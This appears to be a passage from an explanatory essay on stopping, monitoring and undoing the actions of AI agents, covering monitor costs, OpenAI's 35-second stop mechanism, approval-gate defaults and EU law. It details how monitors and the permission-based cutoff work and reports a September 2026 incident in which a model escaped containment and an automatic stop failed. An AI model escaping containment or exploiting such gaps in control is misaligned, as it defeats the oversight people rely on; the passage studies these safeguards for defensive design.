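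Long plans are harder to compensate than short ones. If each compensating step works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five steps will all work only 77 per cent of the time.

Few recovery rates have been measured for real agents. TaskVM succeeded in four of six trials, but six trials are too few to plan around. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly showed how agents use tools and 37 clearly showed how the system records their actions, but only two clearly showed how anyone recovers from an error. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have recovery methods that they do not publish, so the count covers only what outsiders can check.

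Snapshots and compensation are both limited because they depend on the cooperation of anyone outside the system. Fokou accepts that a rollback is not guaranteed to undo a sent e-mail, a published message or a request to another company's service, and recommends human approval before such irreversible actions. A saga can include a step that asks for a payment back, but the recipient decides whether to return it.

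### Stopping without waiting for a person

When harm comes in seconds, a device has to stop the process, as automatic trips do in chemical plants. Stock exchanges also use automatic stops, to give investors time to decide what to do. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt trading automatically for 15 minutes.

Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares traded elsewhere, which kept falling, some of them to a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of those trades, which repaired some of the damage.

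Unlike a price index, an agent's behaviour is hard to reduce to one number with an agreed limit. The non-profit Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) proposed automated monitors that follow an agent as it works, flag anything unusual, and either stop the agent or call a person. It recommended stronger monitoring where the stakes are high, the actions are hard to undo, or the agent can freely choose and combine its tools. Its lead author, Srikumar, argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that restrictions alone are enough only if people can predict how an agent will fail, and that monitoring is for the failures they cannot predict.

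Partnership on AI warned that monitoring could cost about as much as running the agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later gave a lower figure from practice, estimating that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing work it covers, although the share varies a lot between tasks. Simple detectors check every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

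False alarms also take up staff time. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 sessions a day, of which 10 go wrong. It stops nine of those and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. Staff then have about 109 stopped sessions to review, about 100 of them harmless. At five minutes each, the reviews take about nine hours a day, and staff who find a false alarm eleven times out of twelve may stop looking closely.

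### What a 35-second stop changes

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI included it among the safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November.

The news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a job's access to the model. A monitor sends the job's identity to the control system. The next time the job requests output, the computers that run the model check whether it still has permission and refuse the request if it does not. These computers keep a temporary record of permissions, which can take up to 35 seconds to update. If the control system breaks down, they refuse every request it covers until it works again.

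The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. Stopping faster doesn't reduce the time needed to detect a problem and decide to act. Under rules announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The table compares those limits with a September 2026 incident reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

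| Part of the response | OpenAI's limits | September 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Human response | 30 minutes | Acknowledged 3 minutes later |
| Stop | 35 seconds | About 2.5 hours, after the automatic stop failed |
| Total | About 1 hour | Up to about 2 hours 48 minutes |

In September, stopping the run was the slow part of the response. With a working 35-second stop, the run could have ended about 19 minutes after the error. The new system fixes that weakness. Further improvement will have to come mainly from faster alerts and decisions, because if staff use the full hour, reducing the 35 seconds to zero would shorten the response by only 1 per cent.

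Developers can decide in advance when a job should stop, so that nobody has to make the decision at the time. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A person doesn't need half an hour to interpret that signal, because there is no good reason for a training job to be online.

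Even 35 seconds is too long for some harms. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and the script that deleted the 48,000 files could have removed about 16,000 of them in 35 seconds. Refusing the model's next request does not by itself stop a program the model has already started.

Protection is more uneven for customers' own agents. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company can stop some sessions automatically, depending on how the customer's software connects to the model. With other connections, the customer can receive an alert but the agent keeps running, so setting up alerts does not guarantee an automatic stop. One older type of connection has no such monitoring.

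### When silence should mean no

Waits at approval gates add up. An agent that needs six ten-minute approvals during a task finishes an hour later than it would without them. Asking for all six at the start would mean one wait, but the person would have to approve the later steps before knowing how the earlier ones turned out.

The gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Fokou's software sends the request to every channel the user has connected, accepts the first reply, and refuses the action after 300 seconds of silence. It also blocks the action if one of its own checks breaks down. An agent that works at night can mostly do only what needs no approval, since few people will reply within five minutes at that hour.

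Whether refusal is the right default depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action goes ahead, and G the loss if a right one does not. Silence should mean "do not act" when

pH > (1 − p)G.

If 1 per cent of payments are wrong, a wrong payment loses €8,000 and a missed one incurs a €20 late fee, then the expected loss is €80 from paying and €19.80 from not paying, so the agent should not pay. The result is different for an agent deciding whether to block a bank card that looks stolen. If the agent is wrong one time in five, a mistaken block costs the customer €30 in inconvenience and a missed theft costs €500, then the expected loss is €6 from blocking the card and €400 from not blocking it. The agent should block the card and tell someone.

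If no reply counts as approval, the gate only delays the action, and the supervisor has to answer before the delay ends. Whether silence counts as approval or refusal, the gate works only if the request comes before the action takes effect. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents, and only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were.

OpenAI's monitor can automatically pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI says the user can continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* advises users to leave the task stopped if they cannot tell whether continuing is appropriate. It also recommends that users review the work the agent has already done if the system has ended the chat.

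### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, and override or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

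The article sets no time limit for the stop. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a company would find it hard to defend a stop that always comes after the harm. But the company would have to work out for itself how fast the stop needs to be.

The Act originally set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 14 would probably not cover the bookkeeper's agent even then, because paying a firm's invoices is not one of the listed uses.

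### When stopping does harm

The words "in a safe state" matter because stopping an agent partway can leave things worse than letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose an agent moves 600 customer records to a new database one at a time, copying each record and then deleting the original. If somebody stops it halfway, each database holds 300 records, and programs that look in only one will miss half the customers.

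Restarting a paused system can also be dangerous, as an incident at OpenAI showed. A circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computers to models. During the pause, other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the queued changes all ran at once and took several of the systems that run the models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

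People can also react badly to the prospect of a stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the markets on 4 January, the day it took effect, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended it. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the market closed. The rule did not calm the market, but share prices were already falling, so nobody can say how much of the fall it caused.

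These cases are a better reason to design the stop carefully than to do without one. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have helped, and Knight Capital lost about $10 million for each minute that its faulty trading continued. The agent moving the records could copy all 600, check the copies and only then delete the originals. That way, somebody could stop it at any moment and still have a complete set in at least one database. OpenAI's incident suggests that a restarted system should discard its queued changes and work them out again from the current state. A system with no safe stopping point, such as an aircraft in flight, has to keep running in some reduced form while people decide what to do.

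### Whether an undo button makes people careless

People who know they can undo a mistake may check less carefully. An experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s gives some support to this worry. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers noted that drivers with the brakes took more risks. Seat-belt laws are evidence against the worry, since they reduced deaths among car occupants despite predictions that drivers would offset the benefit by driving faster.

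The nearest evidence on agents comes from TaskVM's user study, where a rollback button did not reduce the number of correct interventions. But the study was short and used recorded runs, so it could not show whether months of successful rollbacks would change people's habits.

People would have to become much more careless to cancel the benefit of an undo button on the actions it covers. If undoing an error cuts the loss from €100 to €10, people could make almost ten times as many errors and the firm would still lose less than it did without the button. If the undo fails one time in ten, the average loss per error is €19, and people could still make about five times as many errors.

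The danger is greater where the habit spreads to actions that nobody can undo. Suppose staff make 100 reversible errors a year, and the button saves the firm €9,000 on them. If the same staff then approve irreversible payments more quickly, and wrong payments rise from one a year to three at €8,000 each, the firm loses an extra €16,000. It would then be €7,000 a year worse off than without the button, even though the button still worked for reversible errors.
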